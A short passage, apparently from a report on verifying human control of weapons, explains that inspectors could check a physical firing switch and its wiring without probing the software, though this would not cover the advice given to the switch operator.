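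A simpler inspection could confirm that a person has to operate a physical switch before a weapon can fire. Inspectors could examine the switch and its wiring without sending any inputs to the software, so they would not learn how it responds. However, this inspection would not cover the advice that the person at the switch receives.
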